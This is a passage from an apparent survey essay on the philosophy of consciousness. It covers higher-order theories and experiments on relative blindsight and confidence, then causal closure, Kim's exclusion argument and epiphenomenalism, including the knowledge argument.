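They also scanned people's brains during the task and found that the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front, was more active at the longer delay. *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006) reproduces extracts reporting that parietal areas further back were more active when people answered correctly, but that this activity didn't differ reliably between the two delays. A higher-order theorist would expect roughly this pattern if one part of the brain does the task and another makes the person aware of the result. Rosenthal suggests exploring whether the prefrontal activity might be the higher-order thoughts themselves.

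Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, argue that people were using different visual cues at the two delays. At the shorter delay, the shape and the mask fuse into a single image with four small black triangles of background showing through, and people can work out the shape from the triangles' position. At the longer delay, they see the shape itself. They first repeated the experiment with 30 students and got the same result. They then gave a task without the extra cue to 22 others, who had to say whether a dot was missing from the left or right column of a small array. Accuracy matched at delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and at 56 and 112. Within each pair, people also reported seeing the target about equally often.

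In a third experiment, with 11 students, Jannati and Di Lollo asked people to press the "seen" button if they *thought* they saw the target, instead of "if you actually saw the target". Reports of seeing rose considerably, but accuracy stayed the same. People's answers to "seen or guessed?" therefore depend partly on how strictly they interpret the question, as Phillips argued about patients with blindsight. In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi reported their own replication, in which the effect disappeared when they used a measure of accuracy that didn't depend on how cautiously people answered, or when they varied the standard for reporting awareness. They concluded that relative blindsight in healthy people is only a difference in response bias.

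Maniscalco and Lau (2016), in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, repeated the original finding and compared several mathematical models of it. The best were hierarchical models, in which a later stage judges the quality of an earlier one and produces the report of awareness. FORRT's *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records their study as a success. We can therefore be fairly confident that people's reports differ at the two delays, but not that their experiences do, because a later stage might control how willing people are to say "seen" without changing what they experience.

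Even a real difference in experience would not show that experience contributes nothing to the task. People could have reached the same accuracy in different ways if the triangles helped them at the short delay and a clear conscious view of the shape helped them at the long one.

### Confidence and self-control

*Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?* (Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau, 2015) tested whether awareness affects what people do next. The study relied on a finding that people's confidence depends mostly on the evidence for the answer they choose, and hardly at all on the evidence against it. Participants saw two overlapping striped patterns, one tilted left and the other right, in a background of random dots, and said which pattern was stronger. Strengthening both patterns relative to the dots made participants more confident without making them more accurate.

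In the first experiment, 24 students' confidence ratings averaged 2.42 for the strong patterns and 2.17 for the weak ones, on a four-point scale, while their average accuracy was the same for both. The patterns then served as signals, with one tilt meaning "press the key quickly" and the other "don't press". If awareness helps people control their actions, the students should have done better with the strong patterns, but Koizumi and colleagues found no reliable improvement. The students only became slightly readier to press the key, whichever signal they had received.

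The other three experiments also found no overall benefit:

| Experiment | Signal | Task | People tested | People in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Striped patterns | Press or hold back | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | Moving dots | Press or hold back | 19 | 14 |
| 3 | Striped patterns | Prepare to judge a letter or a number | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | Moving dots | Prepare to judge a letter or a number | 22 | 14 |

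In the third experiment, people responded faster after a strong pattern when the letter or number came 400 milliseconds later, but more slowly when it came 800 milliseconds later.

The matching was imperfect because, with moving dots, the stronger signals also improved accuracy, so Koizumi and colleagues excluded the people whose accuracy had changed most. Shanks's objection to selecting people after the fact applies here, since some of those who remained may still have seen the stronger signals more accurately. But that should have made a benefit easier to find, and they found none. A more serious problem is that the remaining difference in confidence in the second experiment, 2.44 against 2.40, was too small to expect a visible effect on self-control. Participants also rated their confidence in separate sessions, so we have to assume they felt the same confidence while pressing keys.

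Koizumi and colleagues say that their method tests the function of consciousness only if differences in confidence reflect differences in conscious perception. *Confidence Tracks Consciousness* defends confidence ratings as a measure of consciousness. It points out that a rating can be objectively right or wrong, since high confidence in a wrong answer is a mistake, and that researchers can therefore train people, and even animals, to give better ratings.

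Other experiments have changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) did this by giving people feedback about their own brain activity (*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*). Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that prepares movements (*Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*). When they stimulated the area for the response a person had *not* chosen, the person became less confident in correct answers. This probably did not make the picture look fainter. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) report that confidence and experience do not always change together (*Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*). So the experiments by Koizumi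 and colleagues are decent evidence that feeling surer of what one sees does little for these two kinds of control, but much weaker evidence that experience does little for them.

### Telling signals from noise

Some higher-order theorists consider consciousness more useful than Rosenthal does. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) contrasts him with Lau, who holds that the function of consciousness is to check sensory activity against reality. Nerve cells fire spontaneously, and imagining a face uses some of the same brain areas as seeing one. An animal that treated all such activity as information about the world would flee from imaginary predators and learn from events that never happened. It would do better with a mechanism that kept noise and imagination from shaping its beliefs.

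Some evidence suggests that people who monitor their own perception well also use it well. In *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020) showed people a series of images and asked them to judge what kind of source the images came from. People who were good at judging how likely they were to be right were also good at deciding when they had seen enough. This is a correlation, and both abilities might depend on something else, but knowing how good their evidence is would obviously help people decide whether to look for more.

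Rosenthal could accept all this and still deny that it gives consciousness a function. On his theory, sorting signals from noise would not by itself make any state conscious, because a system might do it without producing the thought that one is *seeing* something. On Lau's theory, the sorting makes a sensory state conscious, so its benefit is a benefit of consciousness. The two therefore disagree more about which brain processes give us experience than about what the brain does.

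### Higher-order states about nothing

Block thinks that ambitious higher-order theories fail for another reason. If a visual state and the thought about it are separate, the thought could presumably occur by itself. *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* (2022) describes mild cases of error, in which a higher-order state misdescribes a first-order state that does exist. In the radical case there is no first-order state, and the person has an "empty" thought that she is seeing red. Many higher-order theorists accept that what it is like for her would be just the same as if she were seeing red. In 2011 Block argued that this leads to a contradiction:

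1. A higher-order thought of the right kind is enough for an experience.
2. A state is conscious only if a higher-order thought represents it.
3. Someone with an empty thought that she is seeing red has an experience, by the first claim, and so is in a conscious state.
4. The only relevant state she is in is the thought itself, and no further thought represents it.
5. So, by the second claim, she is not in a conscious state.

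One reply is that the conscious state is the one she seems to herself to be in, even though that state doesn't exist. This avoids the contradiction, but it is odd to call a nonexistent state conscious. Another reply is that the empty thought is itself the experience. A theorist who says this has to give up the second claim as an account of experience, and with it much of the original motivation for the theory.

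A theorist might instead deny that empty higher-order thoughts can occur. *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory* discusses Rosenthal's suggestion that anyone with an independent reason to rule them out could add a provision to the theory that excludes them. But the provision doesn't explain why one brain state could never occur without another. Self-representational theories explain this by identifying the state with the awareness of it. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, Farrell (2017) argues that the dispute depends on what we mean by "something it is like", and concludes that ambitious theories fail.

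The first two replies also have implications for what experience can do. Suppose someone with an empty thought has the full experience of red. She will say she sees something red, but she has no visual information about a red thing, so she can't point to it or judge its shape. Those abilities must then depend on the first-order state, which makes no difference to what her experience is like. This conclusion is stronger than Rosenthal's claim that being conscious adds little to a thought.

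Lau's version is less exposed to the objection. His mechanism classifies activity in the sensory areas as signal or noise, so it needs some activity to classify. It may misclassify noise as a signal, but the noise is still a real state.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

People can report any one row of Sperling's letter arrays but not the whole array. A higher-order theorist would expect them to have some awareness of the states that make up their experience of the array. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (2025) compared how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy for this kind of fleeting visual memory and for longer-lasting working memory. Confidence tracked accuracy less well for the fleeting kind, but still better than chance. Someone who thinks that experience overflows access can say that people experienced more than they could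 monitor, while a higher-order theorist can say that poorer monitoring means poorer experience.

The largest recent test of theories of consciousness was not designed to test higher-order theories. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate consortium tested predictions that supporters of those two theories had agreed on in advance. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the study recorded brain activity in 256 people, and neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theorists had expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, like the one seen when it appeared, but the consortium didn't find it.

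*Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that higher-order theories share the prediction about the prefrontal cortex if they hold that this area supplies the content of visual experience. Theories on which it only makes content from elsewhere conscious are not committed to the prediction. An empty higher-order thought could produce the full experience of red only if the thought itself specified the colour. Repeated failure to find the expected activity in the prefrontal cortex would therefore count most against theories that accept such cases and place higher-order thoughts there.

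Theorists don't agree on what counts as a higher-order representation, which makes tests harder to design. *Toward a universal theory of consciousness* points out that if any transformation of a first-order representation counted, every later layer of an artificial neural network would be a higher-order representation of the earlier layers. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* (2025) describes the same difficulty in building such representations into an AI system. A stricter definition would have to specify what makes a state *about* another state, beyond being caused by it and carrying some of the same information.

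## How the closure of physics threatens to leave experience no causal work

Higher-order theorists disagree about how much being conscious adds to a thought or a perception. Causal closure raises the more general worry that experience can't add anything, because physical events in the brain are already enough to produce everything the body does. This worry affects physicalists as well as dualists.

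### What closure requires

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, states closure as the principle that if a physical event has a cause at a time t, it has a physical cause at t. Without the mention of time, closure would allow a nonphysical pain to be an essential link in a causal chain. If a pinprick caused the pain, and the pain then made the hand pull back, the movement would still have a sufficient physical cause, the pinprick. Kim's version excludes this case by requiring a physical cause at the time of the pain as well.

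If some physical events happen by chance, as quantum mechanics suggests, nothing beforehand is sufficient for them. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* quotes a version by the philosopher David Papineau that allows for this, on which physical causes fix the *chances* of all physical effects. A nonphysical cause would have to alter those chances to make a difference. (Some interactionist dualists think that quantum mechanics leaves room for the mind anyway.)

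Closure allows nonphysical things to exist, such as immaterial souls that never interfere with physical events. It also allows a physical event to have a nonphysical cause in addition to its physical one. To rule that out, we need a further principle about how many causes an event can have.

### From colliding particles to nerve cells

Closure is an empirical claim, and Papineau has traced how scientists came to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) summarizes this history.

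In the early seventeenth century, the "mechanical philosophers" held that material particles affect one another only by impact. Descartes nevertheless thought that the mind moves the body. As *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* explains, his physics conserved the total amount of motion but not its direction, so a mind could change the direction of particles in the brain without breaking any law. Leibniz pointed out that the conserved quantity is actually momentum, which has a direction, so a mind that deflected a particle would break the law.

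Newton's physics again allowed the mind to affect matter, because it set no limit on the kinds of force there might be. Early Newtonians believed in special mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. In the mid-nineteenth century, however, physicists accepted that energy is never created or destroyed. Hermann von Helmholtz, the first to state this principle mathematically in full generality, argued that a life force would make perpetual motion possible. If it could briefly suspend a body's gravity, it could raise the body without using energy, and the body could then do work as it fell.

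Helmholtz's argument counts against forces that arise spontaneously, but not against a mental force that obeys strict laws and releases only as much energy as it has stored. Many people in the late nineteenth century believed in such a force, and the phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of that belief. Papineau thinks that physiology supplied the evidence against it in the twentieth century. Detailed research, especially on nerve cells, found no effects that required forces beyond those at work outside living bodies. By mid-century few scientists believed in special mental forces, and in the 1950s philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism that relied on closure.

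### What the evidence leaves open

Dennett and many others have argued that a nonphysical mind could move matter only by violating the conservation of energy. *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* replies that this begs the question. Energy stays constant only where the laws of nature stay the same over time. If a nonphysical mind acted on the brain, energy might change there while staying constant in refrigerators and stars. Assuming without investigation that energy stays constant in the brain therefore presupposes that no such mind acts on it. Dimitrijević (2019) adds that the usual arguments for closure rule out only mental forces that accelerate things, as Newton's forces do, whereas a mind might instead redistribute energy.

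*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* argues that closure could be false even if every conservation law held everywhere. In its first example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. The fighter pilot helped to cause the destruction without passing any energy to the target. Now suppose that a nonphysical substance called ectoplasm is about to stop a billiard ball, and that another, prevectoplasm, blocks the ectoplasm. The ball rolls into the pocket just as it would in our world, and energy is conserved. But the ball wouldn't have got there without the prevectoplasm, which seems to make the prevectoplasm a nonphysical cause of a physical event. Someone who thinks that a cause must transfer something to its effect can deny this, but without that assumption we can't deduce closure from the laws of physics.

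The case for closure is therefore inductive. Montero and Papineau admit that current physiology doesn't account for every bodily movement, but they argue that there probably aren't any special mental causes, because physiologists have so far found no evidence of them. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt large effects but a weaker reason to doubt small ones, because nobody can yet follow every cell in a living human brain. Still, anyone who believes in such causes has to explain why no sign of them has turned up.

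### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose a headache makes you reach for an aspirin. Let M be the headache, P the brain event on which it depends, and P* the later brain event that starts your hand moving. Kim's argument begins with the common-sense view that M causes P*, and derives a contradiction:

1. M causes P*.
2. M has a physical base, P, which occurs at the same time and guarantees that M occurs.
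3. P is also a sufficient cause of P*.
4. M is not identical with P.
5. M and P do not overdetermine P*, as two bullets overdetermine a death if they strike together and each would have been fatal.
6. If an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, nothing else at that time causes it, except in cases of overdetermination.
7. So M does not cause P*.

Kim calls the sixth step the principle of causal exclusion. He supports the third step in two ways. First, if P guarantees M, and M is enough for P*, then P is enough for P*. Second, by closure, if P* has a cause, it must have a physical cause at the time of the headache, and we can call that cause P. Closure also explains why we should give up M rather than P as the cause. If we gave up P, closure would require another physical cause in its place, and that cause would also compete with M.

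Steps 1 and 3 together imply that P* has two sufficient causes, M and P. The exclusion principle allows this only if M and P are the same cause or P* is overdetermined. If we reject both possibilities, we must conclude that M does not cause P*.

The argument also applies to mental effects, such as a headache making someone irritable. Irritability, like the headache, has a physical base, and Kim argues that the only way to bring it about is to bring about that base. The headache would therefore have to cause a brain event that P already causes. Kim compares mental events to the shadows of a moving car, which regularly follow one another but are all produced by the car.

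Kim's main target is nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones but are not identical with them. The argument applies equally to dualists who accept closure. Kim thinks the outcome matters a great deal, because acting, perceiving, remembering and reasoning all seem to require that mental events have effects.

### Making the two causes one

Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, denies the fourth step. If every mental property is a physical property, there is no separate physical property to compete with it as a cause. The usual objection is that creatures with very different brains can share a mental property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of thinking about the square root of two, which an alien or an android might do without anything physically like a human brain in its head. It is hard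 to see which physical property this thinking could be.

A physicalist can avoid this difficulty by identifying mental events, rather than mental properties, with physical ones. Today's headache might be the same event as P, even if being a headache is not the same property as having a certain pattern of nerve activity. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, argue that Kim's premises support this view. If M and P both cause P*, and P* is not overdetermined, the exclusion principle implies that M and P are one event. To reach his own conclusion, Kim must add that different properties always make different events, which many nonreductive physicalists deny from the start. The added premise also has the odd result that Brutus's killing Caesar and his murdering Caesar are two simultaneous events with the same effects, though nobody would call those effects overdetermined.

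This is a strong objection to the argument as Kim states it, but it leaves open whether the headache has its effects *because it hurts*. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, borrows an example from Fred Dretske in which a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". There is only one shriek, but it breaks the glass because of its loudness and pitch, not its meaning. Similarly, P might move your hand because of its electrical properties and not because of how it feels. To give the feeling itself a causal role, a physicalist has to identify it with a physical property, which the arguments from zombies and from Mary, the colour scientist, aim to rule out.

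### Letting the effect have two causes

Some philosophers accept overdetermination. A dualist could say that every deliberate movement has two independent sufficient causes, one in the brain and one in experience. This need not be a coincidence, because a law of nature might ensure that they always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we know of no other effects in nature that always have two independent causes. Overdetermination also doesn't give experience the causal role people wanted it to have, because you would have reached for the aspirin even without the headache, as long as P had still occurred.

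Physicalists can reply that M and P, unlike the two bullets, are not independent. In *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review of Kim's book, Melnyk gives the example of a man who becomes tipsy after five whiskeys. Drinking the whiskeys was enough to make him tipsy, and so was drinking the alcohol in them. These are different causes, because whiskey isn't pure alcohol, but they are too closely related to overdetermine the effect. Melnyk concludes that the exclusion principle is false. Kim agrees that a mental event and its base don't overdetermine their effects, because real overdetermination involves separate causal chains. He uses this point to support his fifth step, while his critics think it shows that M and P were never competing causes.

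Block argues against the principle by extending it to lower levels. If brain events exclude mental events, then molecules should exclude brain cells, and particles should exclude molecules. If matter turned out to have no smallest parts, every cause would be excluded by a lower-level one, and nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, since physicists haven't settled whether there is a bottom level, it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. No court should accept this argument, so Block rejects the principle.

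Kim could answer that exclusion threatens only properties that we can't reduce to physical ones. If a tumour is nothing more than certain molecules in a certain arrangement, it has all the powers of that arrangement. This is a good answer about tumours but not about experience, because philosophers disagree about whether experience is nothing more than brain activity. Melnyk's reply has a similar limitation. Whiskey and alcohol don't compete as causes because drinking the whiskey includes drinking the alcohol. If only a law of nature connects the headache to the brain event, neither includes the other, and the exclusion principle still looks reasonable.

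### The pigeon and the taxi

A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red sees a crimson tile and pecks it. The crimson color was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a scarlet tile too. Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning specific enough to produce the effect but no more specific than that. On this view, the pigeon pecked because the tile was red, not because it was crimson.

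The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a woman who waves for a taxi. She would still have waved if her desire had taken a slightly different form in her brain, but not if she hadn't had the desire. The desire is therefore proportional to the wave, while its exact neural base is too specific. This reverses Kim's argument, because the mental cause now excludes the physical one.

But closure requires the wave to have a physical cause, and physicalists who give this reply seem to deny that it has one. They can restate closure as the claim that earlier physical conditions and the laws of physics determine every later physical event, or its chances, whether or not we call those conditions causes. They may need to do this anyway, because some philosophers follow Bertrand Russell in thinking that causes don't appear in fundamental physics.

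The more serious objection is that a general cause can still be physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* points out that the temperature of a gas is more general than the movements of its particular molecules, but is simply their average kinetic energy. A desire might likewise be a general type of brain state. Suppose all the brain states that accompany headaches share some general neural feature. Whenever a headache is proportional to an action, this feature is equally proportional to it. Yablo's principle then gives no reason to think that the pain causes the action and the neural feature doesn't.

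### Mouse tails

James Woodward and other interventionists hold that, roughly, A causes B if we could change B by changing A, without affecting B by some other route. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, because pushing the needle down wouldn't change the weather. But if we relieve someone's headache, they stop reaching for the aspirin, so the headache looks like a cause of their reaching for it.

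Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that it makes no sense to try to remove a headache while leaving its neural base alone. An opponent will demand this because the painkiller also changed the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their comparison with mice. Short-tailed mice have short-tailed offspring, but cutting the parents' tails leaves their genes the same and doesn't shorten the offspring's tails. We can discover that the parents' genes matter, and not their tails, because we can change a tail without changing the genes. But if a physical state guarantees a mental state, we can't remove the mental state and keep the physical one. Our failure to find anything that the mental state contributes beyond what the physical state does is therefore no evidence that the mental state does nothing.

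Michael Baumgartner objected that the same fact causes trouble for interventionists. They test for causes by changing one thing and holding its rivals fixed, so if we can't hold P fixed while changing M, we can't establish that M is a cause either. Woodward answered that the test should not require us to hold an event's own base fixed. Even if he is right, dropping that requirement doesn't show that M has effects. Shapiro and Sober's argument also assumes that P could not possibly occur without M. A dualist who thinks that zombies are possible can make sense of removing the headache while keeping the brain event, and will say that the hand would still move.

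Kim thinks this sort of dependence isn't enough for causation, because a cause has to produce its effect. Epiphenomenalists can agree that our actions depend on our experiences in some weaker sense and still say that the brain does all the producing. But requiring production is risky. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* notes evidence that the body moves partly by removing things that would otherwise prevent movement, as the fighter pilot removed the enemy plane. If removing an obstacle isn't causation, mental events don't cause our actions even if those events are physical.

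### Sharing the powers of the brain

Sydney Shoemaker proposed that the causal powers of a mental property are a subset of the powers of each of its possible physical bases. For example, the belief that it is raining could have many neural bases. Each would have some distinctive effects, such as a particular pattern on a brain scan, but all of them can lead you to conclude that you need an umbrella. On Shoemaker's view, the belief has only the powers that these bases share. When you draw the conclusion, the belief is responsible, because the features peculiar to its base on that occasion made no difference. The belief doesn't need any powers that its base lacks, so the two don't compete as causes.

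In 2010 Kim objected that this assumes the belief has causal powers, which is what Shoemaker needed to show. The objection is stronger for experience than for belief. Believing it is raining plausibly consists largely in being ready to draw certain conclusions and act in certain ways, but the way a headache feels doesn't seem to consist in being ready to do anything. If it doesn't, we could list every power that the possible bases of headaches share without mentioning the feeling.

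### Why Kim saved beliefs but not qualia

Kim concludes that mental properties can have effects only if we can reduce them to physical ones, and he thinks we should do this by defining them by their causal roles, as functionalists define pain. Scientists would then look for the state that plays the role. If a certain kind of brain activity plays it in humans, your pain now is that activity and has all its causal powers. We can reduce human pain, canine pain and Martian pain separately, since a different state might play the role in each species. Kim admits that pain in general then has no single set of causal powers. Melnyk complains that Kim never explains how, on this account, being in pain makes any difference, as opposed to being in the underlying brain state.

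Kim thinks we can define beliefs and desires in this way. According to Melnyk, Kim's main reason is that it would be incoherent to deny that something had beliefs and desires if it functioned and behaved exactly as we do. Melnyk replies that philosophers have already described conceivable exceptions, perhaps including Block's machine that looks up all its responses in a stored list. But that machine matches only our behaviour, so it is an exception only if functioning as we do just means behaving as we do.

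If a causal definition captured everything about pain, it would also explain why pain goes with one kind of brain activity and not another. Kim illustrates this with "C-fibres", the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally use as a stand-in for the real neuroscience:

1. Jones's C-fibres are firing.
2. In humans, tissue damage causes C-fibres to fire, and their firing causes winces and groans.
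3. To be in pain is, by definition, to be in a state that tissue damage causes and that causes winces and groans.
4. So Jones is in pain.

Kim thinks the third line is false of pain as we feel it. He argues from the possibility of swapping one quality for another, as in the inverted spectrum, rather than from zombies, which he considers incoherent. Similarly, a state that felt like an itch might play the role of pain. If so, the quality of an experience is not a causal role, so it can't acquire physical powers the way a belief can, and the exclusion argument leaves it with no powers of its own.

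Melnyk objects that being able to conceive of an itch in the role of pain shows only that our *concept* of pain doesn't include that role. Scientists might still discover that pain is a functional state, just as they discovered that water is H2O. Kim argues that such identities only let us redescribe what we have already explained, so we can't support them as the best explanation of the evidence. Melnyk answers that they make our theories simpler, because we need one kind of thing instead of two. This is a reasonable answer, and a type-B materialist who accepts it can avoid Kim's conclusion. But it brings back the dispute about whether experience could be identical with something from which we can't deduce it.

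Even on Kim's view, experience keeps some influence. *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* argues that the similarities and differences among qualia show up in behaviour, so we can in principle reduce those relations. Someone with inverted colours would still see that ripe tomatoes look different from unripe ones, and could sort them as well as anyone else. But according to Kim, the particular way red looks to them has no effect.

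## Epiphenomenalism and knowledge of our own experiences

On Kim's view, the particular way red looks to someone has no effect on what they do. Epiphenomenalists go further and hold that no experience has any physical effect, even on what we say about it. Many critics think that if epiphenomenalism were true, nobody could know that they had experiences.

### From dualism and closure to inert experience

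Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, derives the view roughly as follows:

1. Experiences are not physical.
2. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Our actions don't regularly have a second, nonphysical cause as well.
4. So experiences have no physical effects.
5. Physical events in the brain cause experiences.
6. So epiphenomenalism is true.

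In support of the third step, Strøm-Hansen argues that if the physical causes were always enough, no observation could give us a reason to add a nonphysical one. The fifth step is plausible because damage to the brain often changes what people experience. Someone who rejects it has to say that changes in the brain and in experience match even though neither affects the other, which would be remarkable.

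This argument is meant only to show dualists what follows from closure, not to support dualism. They can avoid the conclusion by rejecting closure. In *Rejecting Epiphobia*, Baysan sees no reason for them to accept a principle that physicalists use to defend physicalism. But the evidence for closure comes largely from physiology, and dualists have as much reason as anyone to take it seriously.

### Why the possibility of zombies is not enough

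Chalmers gave a shorter argument in *The Conscious Mind* that experience is causally irrelevant. Suppose we could remove all experience from our world and be left with a causally closed world. Everything that happened in that world would have a cause other than experience. The same physical events happen in our world, so the same explanations apply here.

But interactionists can accept that a zombie world is possible and say that the same physical events have different causes there. To rule this out, we must assume both that zombies are possible and that the physical is causally closed in our world. Russellian monists can also accept a possible world with our physical structure and no experience. They say that experience underlies that structure in our world and therefore has effects. Chalmers mentioned this option, and he declined to call his view epiphenomenalism because he thought it was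 still an open question whether experience is causally relevant.

A silicon duplicate without experience wouldn't prove epiphenomenalism, just as a mechanical pump doesn't prove that natural hearts do nothing. In *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, Braddock accuses Chalmers of begging the question. He argues that anyone who accepts that a *physical* duplicate could lack experience has already accepted that experience does nothing. This goes too far, since an interactionist can accept that such a duplicate is possible and still hold that experience has effects.

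### Fred, Mary and the knowledge argument

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) is the best-known modern defence of epiphenomenalism. Jackson thought zombie arguments rested on an intuition that some people sincerely lack, and he wanted a starting point that more people would accept.

Frank Jackson's first example is Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. If we blindfold him, shuffle the tomatoes and let him look again, he makes the same two groups. He says that the two colours differ as much as yellow and blue, and his visual system does separate two bands of red light that ours does not distinguish. We could learn every physical fact about Fred and still not know what his extra colour is like. If surgeons could transplant his visual system into someone else, people would be excited to learn what the colour is like.

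Mary is the same case with familiar colours. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. The argument runs:

1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about colour vision, including what causes each brain state and what it causes in turn.
2. When she first sees something red, she learns something about what it is like to see red.
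3. So there is information about experience that is not physical information.
4. So physicalism is false.

Lewis denies that Mary gains any information. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis 1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread whose taste nobody can learn from chemistry lessons. On his account, people who taste it gain a set of abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it and predicting whether they would want more. He compares us to a machine that stores information and also makes a template of any pattern it is shown. The machine might have a complete description of a pattern but no template for it. When it is shown the pattern, it makes a template and so gains an ability but no information.

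This would explain why Mary's lessons didn't help her, but it seems to leave out that, while still in her room, she could have wondered which of several qualities goes with the brain state she was studying. In *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism*, Gertler describes a common dualist view on which Mary becomes directly acquainted with the quality and so discovers which of these possibilities is actual. Some physicalists also accept that Mary becomes acquainted with something, but they say the others were never real possibilities.

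### Lewis on phenomenal information

Jackson took the knowledge argument to support epiphenomenalism only in combination with the view that physical causes explain behaviour. Lewis argued that the link is closer. If there is irreducibly phenomenal information, he claimed, it is inert even if physicalism is false and experiences break the laws of physics. He used this against Jackson, because he assumed that epiphenomenalism is false. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, developed his position from a talk he had given in 1981, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument:

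1. Let V1 and V2 be two possibilities for what someone might learn by tasting Vegemite, and let P1 be a physical state that the taste produces.
2. All our physical information is compatible with a law linking V1 to P1, and equally compatible with a different law linking V2 to P1.
3. So whether the taste is V1 or V2 makes no difference to anything physical.
4. So the phenomenal information concerns something inert.

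But the third step doesn't follow from the second. Suppose that V1 produces P1. V2 might have produced it instead under another law, but V1 would still be the cause in our world. Lewis has shown only that physical evidence couldn't tell us which quality is present, which doesn't imply that the quality has no effects.

### Does pain obviously cause behaviour?

Jackson accepted that qualia, such as the hurtfulness of a pain, have no physical effects. He allowed that they might affect other mental states, and thought they might have to if we are to be aware of them. But if the hurtfulness causes my belief that I am in pain, and the belief makes me say so, then the hurtfulness has a physical effect. An epiphenomenalist therefore has to say either that the hurtfulness doesn't cause such beliefs or that the beliefs also have no physical effects.

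Most people find it obvious that pain makes us pull away and cry out. Epiphenomenalists reply that a single brain event causes both the pain and the movement. Let P1 be that brain event, M the pain, and P2 and P3 the later brain events that lead to the movement:

```
M
↑
P1 → P2 → P3
```

If a physical event P1 is the only cause of both a pain M and another physical event P2, the pain will always accompany P2 without causing it. The pain need not be a cause of P2 even if P2 would not have happened without it. Similarly, it may be true that there would have been no storm if the barometer hadn't fallen, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Jackson's example is a Western in which the image of Lee Marvin's fist crosses the screen and the image of John Wayne's head then jerks the same way. The fist seems to move the head, but the film and the projector produce both images.

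A person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before feeling any pain. People also misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley found that people could feel partly in control of movements they had not controlled. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people sometimes gave reasons for their judgments that were not the real causes.

These findings make it less obvious that pain causes behaviour, but they don't disprove it. Nobody can remove a pain while leaving the physical state P1 exactly as it was, so the evidence for this diagram has to come from the causal closure of the physical world.

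### Evolution and the usefulness of pleasure

Another objection is that natural selection favours traits that help animals survive, and inert qualia could not help. Jackson answers that qualia might be by-products of useful brain processes. The weight of a polar bear's coat, for example, slows the bear down, but it is an unavoidable by-product of the coat's warmth.

William James raised a harder problem for epiphenomenalism. Eating when hungry is generally pleasant, and burning oneself is painful. If feelings had no effects, an animal that enjoyed burns would behave just like one that hated them, so evolution could not have favored the one that hated them. The match between what feels good and what is good for us would then be an unexplained coincidence.

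The philosopher William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on it, answers that evolution can coordinate the underlying brain systems. One system tells things apart by taste, smell and so on, and another, the reward system, makes the animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Animals do better when these systems work together. Robinson adds that "pleasure" refers to the feeling the reward system produces when it encourages repetition, so pleasure will accompany useful activities.

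This explains why the reward system responds to food, but not why its activity feels good. If the same activity had felt like agony, we would hardly call the agony pleasure. Gertler proposes instead that acquaintance with pleasures and pains explains why we form good and bad associations with things, and that these associations affect behaviour. But if pleasures and pains have no effects, they must explain the associations without causing them.

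### Other people's experiences

I can't observe anyone else's pain, so I seem to infer it from their behaviour. Jackson argues that an epiphenomenalist can still make this inference, even if pain doesn't cause behaviour. He compares it to reading in *The Times* that Spurs won, which gives me good reason to think that *The Telegraph* reports it too, though neither paper copies the other. I reason back from one report to the match, and forward from the match to the other report. In the same way, an epiphenomenalist can reason back from someone's groan to its cause in the brain, and forward from that cause to the pain.

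I can also infer other people's experiences more directly. Their bodies are built much like mine, so if a pin hurts me, it probably hurts them. This reasoning infers similar effects from similar causes. Robinson considers it safer than inferring similar causes from similar effects, because very different causes can have much the same effect.

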